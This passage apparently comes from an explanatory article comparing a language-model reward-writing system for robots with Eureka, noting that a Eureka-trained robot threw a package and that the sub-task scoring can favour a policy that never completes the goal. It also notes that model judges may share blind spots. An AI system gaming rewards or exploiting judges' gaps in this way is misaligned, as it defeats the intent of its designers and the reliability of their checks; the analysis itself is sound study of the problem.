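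Lee and colleagues compared their system with Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes rewards and revises them using numerical results. In four tasks for humanoid robots, the two had similar success rates, but the new system followed the instructions more closely. With Eureka, for example, the robot threw the package. In 12 simpler tasks with objects on a table, both methods did much better than the rewards people wrote for the benchmark. But those rewards were fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how well a person would have done with five rounds of revision.

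The instruction here asked for the package to be pushed, so following the sub-tasks was part of the aim. In a game, the same method could favour an agent that follows the plan over one that wins. Suppose one robot completes the first three of four sub-tasks perfectly but never moves the package, so it averages 0.75. Another walks up to the package and gets it to the target without standing behind it or pushing it. If the second robot gets full marks for two sub-tasks and none for the others, it averages 0.5, and the system keeps the reward used to train the first robot, which never moved the package.

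The system can revise its sub-tasks but always keeps the same number of them, so the model can add a missing step only by changing an existing sub-task to include it. The person's instruction still shapes the plan, and the model adds its own description of what each step involves and what counts as success.

Checking those ideas is harder when a model judges the results. GPT-5 writes the sub-tasks and scores the videos during training, and GPT-4.1 rates how well the finished robots follow the instructions. If both models make the same mistake about a video, the final rating may not reveal it. The benchmark's own success test is a separate check, but it would not detect that a package had been thrown to the target.
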